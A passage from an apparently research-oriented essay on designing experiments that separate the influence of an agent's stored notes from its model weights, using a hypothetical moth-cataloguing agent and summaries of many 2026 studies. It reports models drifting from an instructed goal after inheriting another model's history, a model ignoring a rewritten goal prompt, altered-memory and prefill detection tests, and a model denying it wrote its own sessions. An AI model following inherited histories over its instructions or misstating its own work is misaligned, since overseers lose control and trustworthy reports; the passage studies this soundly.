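This could have been a side effect with no influence on the choice. To test that, the researchers took 66 cases in which biased memories had changed a setting for the worse and pushed the activations the other way. The model returned to the correct setting in 49 of them, so the direction was at least part of what caused the drift in this model. Other models may work differently.

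A page of enthusiastic entries about hawk moths could shift the moth agent's activations much as an instruction would, even if the page contains no instructions. An interest that came from the weights might well shift them in the same direction, so measuring activations wouldn't by itself distinguish the effect of the notes from that of an interest. The researcher would still have to vary the notes.

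### Keeping only part of the notes

Partial stores come closer to separating an aim from the facts and skills around it, but they are easy to get wrong because removing one kind of content also changes other things.

In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) removed a plan from an agent's history and measured how much this changed the model's activations before its next action. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an old model, in a simulated household. The change was large at the first action after the plan and about a quarter as large at the second. This drop does not by itself show that the plan soon stops mattering.

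Mehta and Datta list several reasons to doubt that. Removing the plan also shortened the history, shifted the position of later text and changed the structure of the conversation. The agent's later messages could also repeat parts of the plan, so the history might still contain some of it. To isolate what the plan contributes, they call for controls such as filler of the same length and plans with their content shuffled.

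For the moth agent, the researcher could replace "Next: hawk moths" with an equally long line about how the files are named. The researcher would also need to search the store for restatements of the plan, since a catalogue page that ends "hawk moths to follow" contains the plan even if the list of plans is gone.

Any editing should apply to both sides of the comparison. When Mehta and Datta deleted reasoning text from only one of two histories, the model's activations differed even before the plan appeared, where they should have been identical. If a language model rewrites the moth notes to remove the plans, it should also rewrite the intact notes in the same way, with the plans left in. Otherwise the two stores will also differ in style.

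Deleting text at random is another useful control. Liu and Ding built a system that chooses which memories an assistant sees, and tested it on factual questions where a user's stored preferences could distort the answer. The assistant failed on 45.2% of questions when it saw every retrieved memory, 23.3% when it saw only the system's selection, and 31.7% when it saw the same number of memories chosen at random. The improvement with random selection was more than half as large as with the system's selection, though the comparison is rough because the layout of the memories also changed. A researcher who deletes ten lines containing plans from the moth notes should also make copies with ten random lines deleted.

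An agent whose memory store contains plans but no facts can fail simply because it lacks information. In a separate test, Mehta and Datta shortened an agent's history to its instructions and four latest messages. It succeeded 22.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% with the full history. When they also kept the plan, the rate was 20.7%. They no longer had the task-by-task records needed to calculate error ranges, but there is no sign that the plan helped. The agent presumably needed its observations, such as where it had already looked. Similarly, an agent that reads "continue the moth catalogue" but has no pages may give up because it can't find anything to continue.

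The reverse edit keeps facts and know-how but removes the reasoning behind them. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that learns to play unfamiliar games by maintaining a program that models how each game works. In one experiment, the researchers stripped the comments and explanations from the saved program but kept the code and the agent's observations. The agent then needed an average of 438 actions to clear the third level, up from 217.

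Two slow runs account for most of the difference between the averages. Of the five runs without explanations, three took between 249 and 289 actions, close to the range of 169 to 277 for the five runs with them. The other two took 626 and 756. Losing the explanations seems mainly to have raised the risk of a very slow run. If partial moth notes have the same kind of effect, most copies might behave as usual while a few behave completely differently, and the average would describe neither group.

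### Intact, blank and shuffled memory

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, provide a well-controlled fork. They had trained a small model to keep notes in files while it shopped, repaired software, researched questions and built machine-learning models. For this test they held its weights fixed. Each agent worked until the scaffold first replaced its context, and by then it had to have written at least one note. The researchers then continued it from the same saved state in three ways:

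- **Intact:** the memory files stayed as they were.
- **Blank:** the files kept their names and locations but lost their contents.
- **Shuffled:** the files received text of matched length from a different task of the same type.

The instructions, the other files and the remaining budget of actions were identical. Averaged over the four types of work, the success rate fell by 14.1 percentage points with blank memory and 11.5 points with shuffled memory. Both changes reduced success in every type. Shuffled notes may have done slightly less harm because notes from a similar task still contain useful know-how, but the gap is small and could be due to chance.

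Because shuffled memory kept the quantity of text roughly constant, the agents must have been using the content of their notes. This finding concerns competence, because the outcome was success at an assigned task. The largest fall with blank memory, 29.4 points, was in shopping, where an agent had to make six related purchases and lost the transcript after each one. An agent that has lost the customer's request will buy the wrong thing regardless of how motivated it is to complete the task.

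An agent's success at a task is not a reliable measure of its motivation. Suppose a copy of the moth agent keeps its plan but loses its pages, and spends the whole morning trying to work out which species it had covered. It finishes nothing, so its success score would be zero, yet it has shown more persistence than a copy that adds an easy page and then turns to chess. Good notes on bridges, meanwhile, would probably help almost any agent describe bridges well, including one that would never choose bridges as a topic.

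A study of motivation can use this fork if it gives the copies free time instead of an assigned task, and records which project each copy opens first and how much of its budget it spends there. The study can record success separately, to check whether each copy was able to do what it was trying to do.

### Installing the opposite history

Blank and shuffled notes remove information the agent would otherwise have. A stronger test is to give the agent a complete, believable history that supports a different course of action, and to predict in advance what the agent should do if its notes determine its behavior.

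In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested two robot control models in simulation. In their main task, a robot takes a block from one of several trays and later has to return it to the same tray. When it has to choose, its camera image and instructions don't show which tray that was, so it can only know from memory. The researchers paused runs and replaced the robot's history with one from a run in which the block had come from a different tray.

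When the researchers replaced the robot's history with the opposite one, all 48 continuations for each model went to the tray in that history, and none completed the original task. When they put back the robot's own history as a sham replacement, 48 of 48 continuations succeeded with one model and 47 of 48 with the other. When they cleared the memory of one of the models, it succeeded in only 5 of 24 continuations after an early clearing and 6 of 24 after a later one.

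Clearing the memory shows that the robot needs it. Replacing it with the opposite history gives a much more specific result. It shows that the memory's content determines which tray the robot chooses, because a general disruption would be unlikely to send every robot to the tray the researchers had predicted.

Even so, a change in behavior is weak evidence if the measure is too broad. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, swapping the memory changed the robot's movements in all 24 pairs of trials but never changed its destination. Bridge notes could similarly change the moth agent's tone, or the order in which it opens files, while it keeps working on moths. The researcher should measure which project the agent chooses, and write the rules for classifying projects beforehand.

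When the researchers replaced the history early in a run, the first movements were ambiguous in every case, but all the robots later went to the tray in the new history. An agent might similarly spend its first hour reading old files whatever its notes contain, so the researcher should watch the whole morning.

The same block-returning task gave far less clear results on physical robots. The robot chose the correct tray in only 6 of 32 attempts. Random variation between repeated trials changed its movements about nine times as much as swapping its memory did. Without repeating trials under the same history, a researcher could have mistaken that variation for an effect of memory.

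Zhang and colleagues also tested histories that shouldn't matter. They had the robot take different detours to the same point, and set a limit in advance on how much the detour could change the robot's choices. They accepted the detour as irrelevant only because the whole confidence interval fell inside that limit. The same rule would suit neutral notes, since a small study can easily miss a real effect.

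### The opposite history for the moth agent

The robot had an assigned task, and its memory held a fact that was correct until the researchers changed it, so the robot was right to follow its memory. A note about a free day records an aim, and no choice is correct, so a language model's notes don't have to reach 48 out of 48.

The design still transfers to the moth agent. Every copy of the agent gets a store containing two half-finished catalogues, one of moths and one of bridges, with similar amounts of work done and similar gaps. The catalogues serve the same purpose as the uninformative camera image, because the pages alone don't reveal which project to continue. Half of the copies read a note saying they have been working on moths and plan to continue. The other half read the same note about bridges, in the same words wherever possible. The same model writes and reads all the notes, so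 differences in how models read each other's notes don't affect the comparison.

If every copy continues the project described in its notes, the notes are determining the subject. If the weights favor moths, copies should switch from bridges to moths more often than from moths to bridges. A model that ignores its notes and has no preference would switch equally often in both directions.

The lopsided result may have more ordinary explanations. The moth pages might be better written, so the researcher should repeat the test with a new pair of catalogues. They might also come first in the store, so the researcher should reverse the order for half of the copies in each group. The plan to work on bridges could also look odd in a store whose older notes are all about moths, and an agent that notices the mismatch could return to moths because it distrusts the note. Giving each copy a full, consistent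 history avoids this mismatch. Changing only the final plan risks it, but keeps the facts constant. Running both versions would show whether the mismatch affects the result.

The test also compares moths with only one other subject, bridges. A model that leaves bridges for moths may be drawn to moths, or it may just dislike bridges. Running the same test with tides, chess and fonts would help to tell these apart, because a model drawn to moths should return to them from most other subjects, while one that just dislikes bridges should stay with tides.

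## Ruling out effects of the replacement procedure

Suppose a researcher replaces the moth agent's notes with notes about bridges, and copies of the agent abandon their catalogue. The plan in the new notes may have drawn them to bridges, but the replacement could also have affected them in other ways. For example, the scaffold's search may have stopped finding a useful note about the file system, or the new files may all have this morning's date. The researcher has to rule out these side effects before concluding that the meaning of the notes caused the change.

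### Keeping retrieval fixed

If every copy reads its whole store, retrieval can't differ between them. But a store that has grown for months won't fit in the context window, so the scaffold has to search it, often by comparing each note with the current situation. Changing "hawk moths" to "suspension bridges" can change a note's rank in the search results, so the agent may receive a different set of notes.

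Lu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use*, show how badly replacing memory entries can distort a comparison. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a store of rules and worked examples for arithmetic problems. They then repaired some entries, corrupted others in a matching version of the store, and let retrieval run again. On ASDiv, one problem set, retrieval returned the same entries as before for only about 1% of problems. Accuracy fell by 3.0 percentage points with the repairs and 4.2 with the corruptions. On MultiArith, another set, repairing the entries seemed to do twice as much harm as corrupting them (2.2 points against 1.1).

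The remedy is to record which entries the original store supplied for each problem, then run the model again with edited text in the same places. The effect of an edit is the average over problems of:

Y(x, R(x, M), m̃) − Y(x, R(x, M), m)

Here x is the problem, M is the original store, and R(x, M) is the set of entries retrieved from M. The original text is m, the edited text is m̃, and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. R(x, M) is the same in both terms, so only the wording differs. Measured this way, repairs raised accuracy by 1.5 points on ASDiv and 1.1 on MultiArith, while corruptions raised it by 0.2 and 0.6 points, respectively. The apparent harm had come from retrieving different entries.

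The remaining effect was small. Among the 105 ASDiv problems for which an edited entry was retrieved, the model was right on 14 only with the repaired version and on 8 only with the corrupted version. Chance would produce such a split about one time in seven. Lu and colleagues report a much smaller probability, 0.002, but they appear to have tested whether the differences were concentrated in those problems. That is nearly guaranteed, because the model received identical text for all the others. The result does confirm that the edits affected answers only when an edited entry was retrieved.

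For the moth agent, the researcher can give each copy the same notes at the start of the morning. Later searches are harder to control because copies that choose different projects will look for different things. To support a claim about the whole system, the researcher should also do runs in which the copies retrieve notes freely, since a new plan affects the agent partly by changing which notes it retrieves. The difference between the two sets of runs shows how much of the effect depends on retrieval.

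### Putting the same notes back

A sham replacement removes an agent's notes and puts them back, using the same procedure as the real swap. In the earlier experiment with robots and trays, nearly every robot still succeeded after the researchers restored its own history, so the procedure itself did little harm there, though it sometimes does more in other cases.

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested a simulated robot that sees a colored cube and must later touch the cube of the same color. It made two attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. Just before the second attempt, the researchers changed that memory and counted how often a success became a failure or a failure became a success. They did this for 388 pairs of runs:

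| Change to memory | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| None, exact repeat | 0% |
| Same contents, with each number moved by the smallest possible step | 11.9% |
| Contents from another run with the same color | 13.1% |
| Contents from another run with a different color | 14.2% |

Replacing the remembered color with a different one added only about 1 percentage point (90% interval −2.3 to 4.4) to the effect of a same-color swap, which changed practically no content. A researcher who ran only the first and last conditions would miss this and might conclude that the color had decided 14.2% of outcomes.

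The study doesn't establish what caused the 11.9%. The exact repeat skipped the routine that installed the altered memories, so either the routine or the tiny numerical change could be responsible. Reinstalling the original numbers unchanged would have isolated the routine's effect.

The robot also barely needed its memory, because it saw the color again on the second attempt. Its usual success rate was close to chance, at 34.0% with three cubes and 23.5% with five. The result is therefore a reason to be careful with the procedure, but only weak evidence about whether robots use what they remember.

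Overall success rates would have hidden most of the disturbance. With three cubes, swapping in a different color changed 16.1% of outcomes but moved the success rate by only 3.6 points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Counting changed outcomes works here because an exact repeat always gave the same result. Language models often respond differently to the same request, so studies of them usually have to compare rates between groups.

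Suppose 80% of moth agents return to moths when their notes are left untouched, 65% when they get their own notes back, and 30% when they get bridge notes. The procedure then accounts for 15 points of the 50-point fall, leaving at most 35 for the new notes. The researcher should look for the cause of the 15 points, such as new file dates or a different file order, and fix it before running the main comparison.

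### Hiding the condition from the judge

Some mornings are hard to classify, such as when an agent corrects a moth page and then drafts an outline about bridges. A judge who knows that the agent received bridge notes may be more likely to record a switch. Blind scoring prevents this by not telling the judge, whether a person or a model, which condition the agent was in.

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides which memories an assistant should keep. The system generates one response with a candidate memory and one without. A judge sees the two responses in random order and picks the better one, without seeing the memory or knowing which response was generated with it. A separate auditor sees the memory and decides whether it changed the response. A study of motivation can divide the work in the same way, because a judge needs the agent's notes to decide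 whether they influenced the agent, but not to decide what the agent did.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the blind judge, the system matched users' own decisions about what to store 72.6% of the time, down from 75.2%. This drop doesn't measure the value of blinding, because they removed the judge instead of telling it the condition. Blinding is worth doing because it takes little effort and removes an obvious source of bias.

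Blinding raters takes some care because an agent's logs contain many clues to its condition. The researcher should remove the notes, the condition labels and remarks such as "my notes say to work on bridges" before raters see the logs. Better still, the main outcome can be one that takes no judgment to score, such as which project's files the agent edits first.

### Restoring a self-description but keeping the memory

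Any change to the context may alter a model's responses, even when the replacement is careful and the judge is blind. Two experiments in *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) show how easily this effect can be mistaken for the lasting influence of memory.

In the first, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini started with a self-description that emphasized careful reasoning and uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favored short, decisive answers, and the agent built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

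GPT-4.1 scored the agent's responses to five workplace problems, such as how to handle a suspicious payment. The score for a concise, decisive style was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that remained was:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The memories probably did keep the agent decisive, which is unsurprising because they recorded users asking for speed. An agent that had gathered similar memories under its original description might have scored just as high. Without that condition, the 68% isn't evidence that the temporary description itself had a lasting effect. The judge also rated how well each response fitted the current description, so it presumably saw that description and could tell some of the conditions apart.

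The second experiment used no judge. Tallam gave GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models, ten workplace problems with three repeats of each. The memory was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the problems. Tallam measured how much each response differed from the control response, which came from the original description without memory. One measure counted the character edits needed to turn one response into the other. The second compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

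| Model and measure | Control | New description | New description and memory | Original description restored, memory kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, embedding distance | 0 | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 |
| GPT-4o mini, characters per response | 1,580 | 508 | 318 | 575 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, embedding distance | 0 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, characters per response | 1,726 | 1,530 | 818 | 1,143 |

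After the restoration, the embedding distance was on average 78% of its earlier value for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Haiku. The new description alone, without any memory, had moved the responses about as far. The memory may have preserved the change in style, or almost any change to the context may move a response by about 0.15. Tallam acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

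Distance also measures only how much a response differs from the control, so a response can be far from the control without being more decisive. The control's distance is zero only because Tallam compared each control response with itself, and a second control response might have differed from the first.

Length is a further problem. Turning a 575-character response into one of 1,580 characters requires adding at least 1,005 characters, or 64% of the longer text. GPT-4o mini's edit distance after the restoration was 0.76, so length alone could account for most of it. Tallam puts more weight on embeddings because their distance measure ignores length, but this refers to the magnitude of the embedding vector, not the length of the text. A much shorter response has to leave things out, which can change its embedding.

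Models can be very sensitive to context in general. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), assistants wrote notes after a chat and recorded a passing remark by the user as a lasting trait, such as anxiety about numbers. A Gemini model then omitted important information from 30% of its answers, compared with 16% at baseline. After the same chat without the remark, it still did so in 27%, so most of the increase came from the chat and its notes rather than from the remark.

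### Restoring the prompt and clearing the memory

Tallam planned a larger study with a condition that restores the original description and clears the memory. A hosted model that keeps nothing between calls would then receive exactly the same text as in the control, with the same description, the same task and an empty memory. As when the moth agent's store is erased, behavior is guaranteed to return to normal, apart from chance variation, so the return is not evidence of recovery.

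The condition is still useful. Comparing the two requests character by character shows whether the clearing worked, since a leftover file would make them differ. If the requests match, the differences between their responses show how much variation chance alone produces.

It also provides a fair baseline for the agent that kept its memory, because the two now differ only in that memory. Tallam proposes dividing the first distance from the control by the second:

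distance with memory kept / distance with memory cleared

A ratio above 1 would mean the memory changes responses more than chance does. But the denominator, chance variation, should be close to zero, which makes the ratio unstable. If the distance with memory is 0.15, the ratio is 15 when chance variation is 0.01 and 150 when it is 0.001. Subtracting one distance from the other avoids this.

Neither calculation isolates the effect of the memory's content, so Tallam's plan also includes irrelevant filler of the same length, which serves the same purpose as neutral notes.

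### Whether the agent notices altered notes

An agent that suspects tampering may disregard its notes, and a researcher could mistake this for a preference. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes informal trials in which researchers altered an agent's memory store during research tasks. When they changed a plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the new plan without objection. When they changed an established fact a few steps later, the agent often noticed, because the original search results were still in its context. Once a context reset had removed those results, the agent never recovered from a changed fact. The moth agent similarly lacks evidence of a change each morning, unless other pages in its store contradict the plan.

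In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models detect altered text in conversations. They found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text favoring the other option into the model's own turns. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own text. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. But in a separate test where models only had to continue altered conversations, they almost never mentioned the changes. These models are no longer the newest, and later ones may notice more.

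A model can also resist altered text without identifying it. In 28% of trials where Wang and colleagues inserted a false earlier answer, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without flagging the answer. In only 4% did it flag the answer but go along with it. Writing style mainly affected detection, while resistance depended much more on whether the text opposed the model's preference. This is fairly encouraging for tests that use opposite notes, because it suggests that a model can return to moths without detecting that a note was forged.

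Who wrote the notes might affect behavior more subtly. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Each of five models had lower entropy when processing its own text than when processing another model's. An agent given another model's notes might therefore choose more erratically and leave moths more often for that reason alone. Explicit recognition of authorship relied on a different mechanism, so an agent that reports nothing unusual could still be affected. The effect was strongest in the assistant's own turns and may be weaker for notes that arrive through a tool.

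The researcher can limit these effects by having the agent's own model rewrite all the notes in the same way, as with partial stores. The researcher should also inspect the raw text the model receives. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue to who had written the text. Another useful control is a set of altered notes that still favors moths. If copies with those notes also abandon moths, the alteration may be disturbing them regardless of the plan.

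Asking about tampering can create suspicion, so the researcher should wait until the agent has chosen a project and then ask a separate copy. Some copies with genuine notes should get the same question, because models can disown their own work. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its successful programming sessions. Copies that report tampering should stay in the main analysis, because several models detected insertions more often when the text opposed their preferences. Excluding these copies could therefore remove the ones most strongly drawn to moths.

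### A checklist for replacing notes

1. Choose the main outcome and the rules for scoring it before running any copies.
2. Save the original store, including file dates and order, and record which notes retrieval selects.
3. Have the same model rewrite all the notes in the same way, including those whose meaning stays the same.
4. Install every version with the same procedure, and include a sham replacement and an untouched group.
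5. Keep the retrieved notes in the same positions, then compare the full inputs to check that only the intended text differs.
6. Repeat the control to measure chance variation, and add filler of the same length to measure general sensitivity to context.
7. Remove clues to the condition before scoring, and check whether response length could explain the result.
8. After recording the agents' choices, ask separate copies with altered and unaltered notes whether anyone changed them.

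## Exchanging histories between models and between agents

Most of the tests so far give one model different notes. They can show that notes affect what an agent works on, but testing whether the weights do too requires a second model. Suppose an agent running on model A has spent ten days studying moths, while an agent running on model B, with the same prompt and tools, has spent ten days studying bridges. The models may have different interests, or each may have started its project by chance and then followed its notes. To find out, a researcher can exchange the histories, giving each model the notes the other wrote.

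### Two writers and two readers

In the full design, each writer's store goes to both readers, which makes four combinations. The table shows what the copies would do under three simple patterns.

| Combination | Behavior stays with the reader | Behavior moves with the history | Behavior depends on the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads A's moth notes | Moths | Moths | Moths |
| A reads B's bridge notes | Moths | Bridges | Neither |
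| B reads A's moth notes | Bridges | Moths | Neither |
| B reads B's bridge notes | Bridges | Bridges | Bridges |

The first and last rows are the same under every pattern, so researchers can distinguish between the patterns only by exchanging the notes, not by watching the two original agents for longer.

If each model behaves as it did before the swap, the difference between the agents comes from the models' weights, at least under this prompt. If each model instead follows the history it receives, the notes determine the subject, but this doesn't explain why A began with moths. A may have had a real preference on the first morning, while B may continue any project it finds. B may also have a preference of its own that is too weak to overcome ten days of notes. The researcher therefore also needs trials with an empty store to measure what each model chooses without notes.

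In the last column, each model continues only the notes it wrote itself. This may be because it recognizes its own work or because it finds the other model's notes hard to use. In real results, a model will usually continue notes some of the time rather than always or never, and the results may mix all three patterns.

This simple version has a confound, because A wrote all the moth notes and B wrote all the bridge notes. If B drops the moth catalogue, the reason could be the subject or the author. To separate the two, the researcher can have each model work on both projects and write a store for each. The subject matters if B then drops the moth project no matter who wrote the notes, while the authorship or quality of the notes matters if B drops A's notes on either subject.

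### Habits that move with a history

A model that reads another model's history can pick up more than its subject matter. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model begin a long task and another finish it. In a shopping task, the agent bought six compatible products on a shared budget, one per session. In a travel task, it added one traveler per session to a group's itinerary. In a search task, it answered a series of questions that built on each other. The second model took over after about a quarter, half or three quarters of the sessions and received the first model's full history, including its reasoning. The researchers tested three pairs drawn from four models.

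Readers generally did better with a stronger model's history than with their own, and worse with a weaker model's. The change in a reader's score correlated at 0.93 with the gap between the two models' usual scores. A stronger model also leaves more correct purchases behind, which would help any successor. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs whose histories had the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The effects shrank, but the correlation was still 0.91.

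Two histories matched on success can still differ, since two wrong purchases can leave different amounts of money. The correlation is also somewhat inflated, because both quantities subtract the reader's usual score and any chance error in that score shifts them in the same direction. Still, such errors are unlikely to explain most of a correlation this strong.

To measure changes in habits, the researchers used a normalized shift:

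π = (v_X→Y − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y)

Here π measures change and no longer stands for the policy. X is the writer and Y is the reader. The values v_X and v_Y are each model's average on some feature of behavior, such as the number of words in a search, when it continues its own history. The value v_X→Y is the reader's average when it continues the writer's history. A π of 0 means the reader behaved as usual, and a π of 1 means it matched the writer. A negative π means it moved away from the writer, and a π above 1 means it overshot.

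When each model shopped with its own history, the small Qwen3.5-4B used 3.8 words per search and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.2. When given the other's history, each model came close to the other's search length. The small model had a π of 0.94, or about 7.9 words per search, and the larger model had a π of 0.85, or about 4.5 words.

Choi and colleagues also tried removing the writer's reasoning from the history, and replacing each session with a summary. These are some of the resulting values of π:

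| Habit | Reader | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per search | Small model | 0.94 | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Words per search | Large model | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Stating a plan while reasoning | Small model | 1.06 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Stating a plan while reasoning | Large model | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Filling in meals in an itinerary | Small model | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
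| Filling in meals in an itinerary | Large model | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.37 |

Removing the reasoning from the history mostly eliminated the transfer of a reasoning habit. Search length transferred better, presumably because the old searches were still in the history to imitate. Summaries usually weakened transfer further, though the small model's itineraries were an exception. In the search task, where the scaffold often compacted the history, habits also transferred less after the first compaction.

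The normalized shift, like Tallam's ratio, is unstable when its denominator is close to zero, so the researchers left out features where the gap between the models was 0.04 or less, or under a quarter of the standard deviation across tasks.

A change that has nothing to do with the writer can also look like transfer. In the search task, π for the number of searches was 4.04 when the small model read the larger one's summarized history, and −3.93 in the other direction. These values correspond to about 8 and 10 searches per session for the two readers, compared with 3 and 4 when each had its own full history. Summaries made both models search more, whichever model had written the history. The fair baseline would have been each reader's own history, summarized in the same way.

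These agents could choose how to shop but not whether to shop, and the researchers report a single run of each condition. The study is therefore evidence that ways of working transfer, but it doesn't establish whether interests do. A model that inherits the moth notes might copy their style but write about bridges. A study of motivation should compute π separately for the choice of project and for habits of style.

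### Exchanging personas and memories

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that did have free choice. Fifty agents lived in a simulated world with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. Each had a fixed persona in its prompt and a memory it wrote itself, but none had a goal. The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting state, for about 700 simulated hours in total. At set times they saved every agent and gave personality tests to copies outside the world, so the tests could not affect events inside it.

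In every world, the agents first talked with many others and then settled on a few lasting partners. Across the ten worlds, 544 different pairs became lasting partners at least once, but about two thirds did so in only one world. Someone who watched a single run could easily have mistaken an accidental friendship for a deep affinity. However, 23 pairs formed in four or more worlds, compared with about 12 expected if each agent had kept the same number of partners but they had been chosen at random. Memories were empty at the start, so the extra recurrences must come from something the worlds shared, such as the personas. These extra recurrences did not appear in ten worlds where the same personas ran on a different model, Llama 4 Scout.

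For the transplants, the researchers used a separate world that also contained an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They exchanged personas or memories between this agent and twenty ordinary ones, and tested copies on 105 personality measures. On the scale below, 0 is the center of the ordinary group and 1 is the farthest point the authoritarian agent reached.

| Persona | Memory | Average distance |
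|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary agent's | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian agent's | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary agent's | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian agent's | 0.90 |

Alisch and colleagues conclude that either transplant moved the recipient about 60% of the way toward the donor, with memory moving it slightly farther. That estimate uses the agents' raw positions on the scale. Measured from the ordinary agents' average distance to the authoritarian agent's, as the normalized shift would be, the figures are 59% for memory and 53% for persona. Distance from the center also doesn't show direction, although the altered agents fall between the two groups in a plot of the main dimensions.

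All of these agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B, so the four rows of the table compare the effects of a prompt and a memory, not of different weights. The results therefore don't imply that memory accounts for 60% of an agent's character and leaves at most 40% to the weights. Weights may matter a great deal in this kind of world. When the ordinary personas ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents kept up lasting contact with an average of 39 of the 49 others, compared with 3.2 on the Qwen model. That result comes from a single world, and nobody exchanged memories between the two models.

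The authoritarian agent wrote the memory while following its persona, so the notes were not a pure record of experience and may well restate the persona that the transplant was supposed to leave behind. Because all twenty recipients got their memories from this one donor, the experiment measures that donor's effect well but can't show how much the effect varies between donors.

The researchers also swapped the memories and conversation histories of two active agents, kept their personas in place, and restarted the world. The agent that received the history of one called Leonard sent 1,148 messages to others in a day, compared with 53 when the world continued without the swap. Leonard's former close partners received 37% of the 1,148 messages. That share is hard to interpret because those partners were also among the most active posters, and any agent sending that many messages would reach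 them often.

Without the exchange, Leonard's main partner, Mary, sent his account 574 messages. After the exchange, she sent that account none and sent 30 to the account that now had Leonard's history. Other agents' responses can therefore help keep an agent on the same course, and these responses aren't contained in its weights or its own notes. This is a reason for a study of lasting interests to run some trials with the agent alone in the environment.

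### Histories that pursue another goal

A history can also conflict with an instruction. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. They instructed each agent to maximize profit and ignore emissions, while stakeholders sent messages pressing it to do the opposite. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, gradually drifted toward what the stakeholders wanted. Seven newer models and variants showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

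The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and generally went further. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximizing profit. All the models received the same history and prompt, so they differed because of how each responds to such a history. But every takeover used the same GPT-4o-mini run, and a different run might have been easier or harder to resist.

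In another test, each model continued its own history. After the model had maximized profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the original prompt to make the goal minimizing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

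Here the weights stayed the same while the prompt conflicted with the history, and two models followed the history. The moth agent's prompt on a free day contains no instruction that conflicts with its history, so that history could easily have more influence than the histories did here. But these models are about a year old, and current ones may handle the conflict better.

Menon and colleagues had suspected that models would be especially likely to stay consistent with their own past messages, but their experiments can't settle this. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed GPT-4o-mini's drift but readily abandoned its own earlier goal. This might suggest the reverse, although the two tests also differed in their goals, length and change of prompt. The crossed design allows a fair comparison by giving a model two histories of pursuing the same goal for the same number of steps, one its own and one another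 model's.

Recovery also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift, and only Qwen3-235B still showed much of it.

Some of the apparent loyalty to an old goal came simply from models leaving existing investments in place. When the goal changed from cutting emissions to making profit, several models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the green stocks they already held, which the researchers count as drift. In one comparison, GPT-5-mini had similar trouble until the prompt stated that the goal also covered existing investments. The old portfolio was part of the environment and would have remained even if the researchers had deleted the whole history. The same is true of a half-finished catalogue in the moth agent's folder.

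### Separating the text from the files

A transplant can therefore move the notes, the files, or both. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in programming tasks. One model started a repair and another took over. The second model always received the files as the first had left them, with either the full history or none of it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven possible switch points.

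| Reader and writer | Reader alone from the start | Full history and files | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 continues Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol continues Luna | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 continues Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna continues Sol | 63.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

In the first two rows, a stronger model continues a weaker one's work and does better without the history. Dropping Luna's history recovered 12.2 of the 16.2 percentage points that Sol had lost. In the last two rows, the weaker model takes over and the history helps it, though the files alone gave Luna about two thirds of its improvement.

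Transferring memory between a strong model and a weak one can help or harm the recipient, depending on the direction. If a strong model gives up on a weak model's moth catalogue, it may have found the notes confusing rather than disliked the subject. The researcher can check by giving some copies of the strong model only the catalogue pages and others only the notes.

### When one model writes better notes

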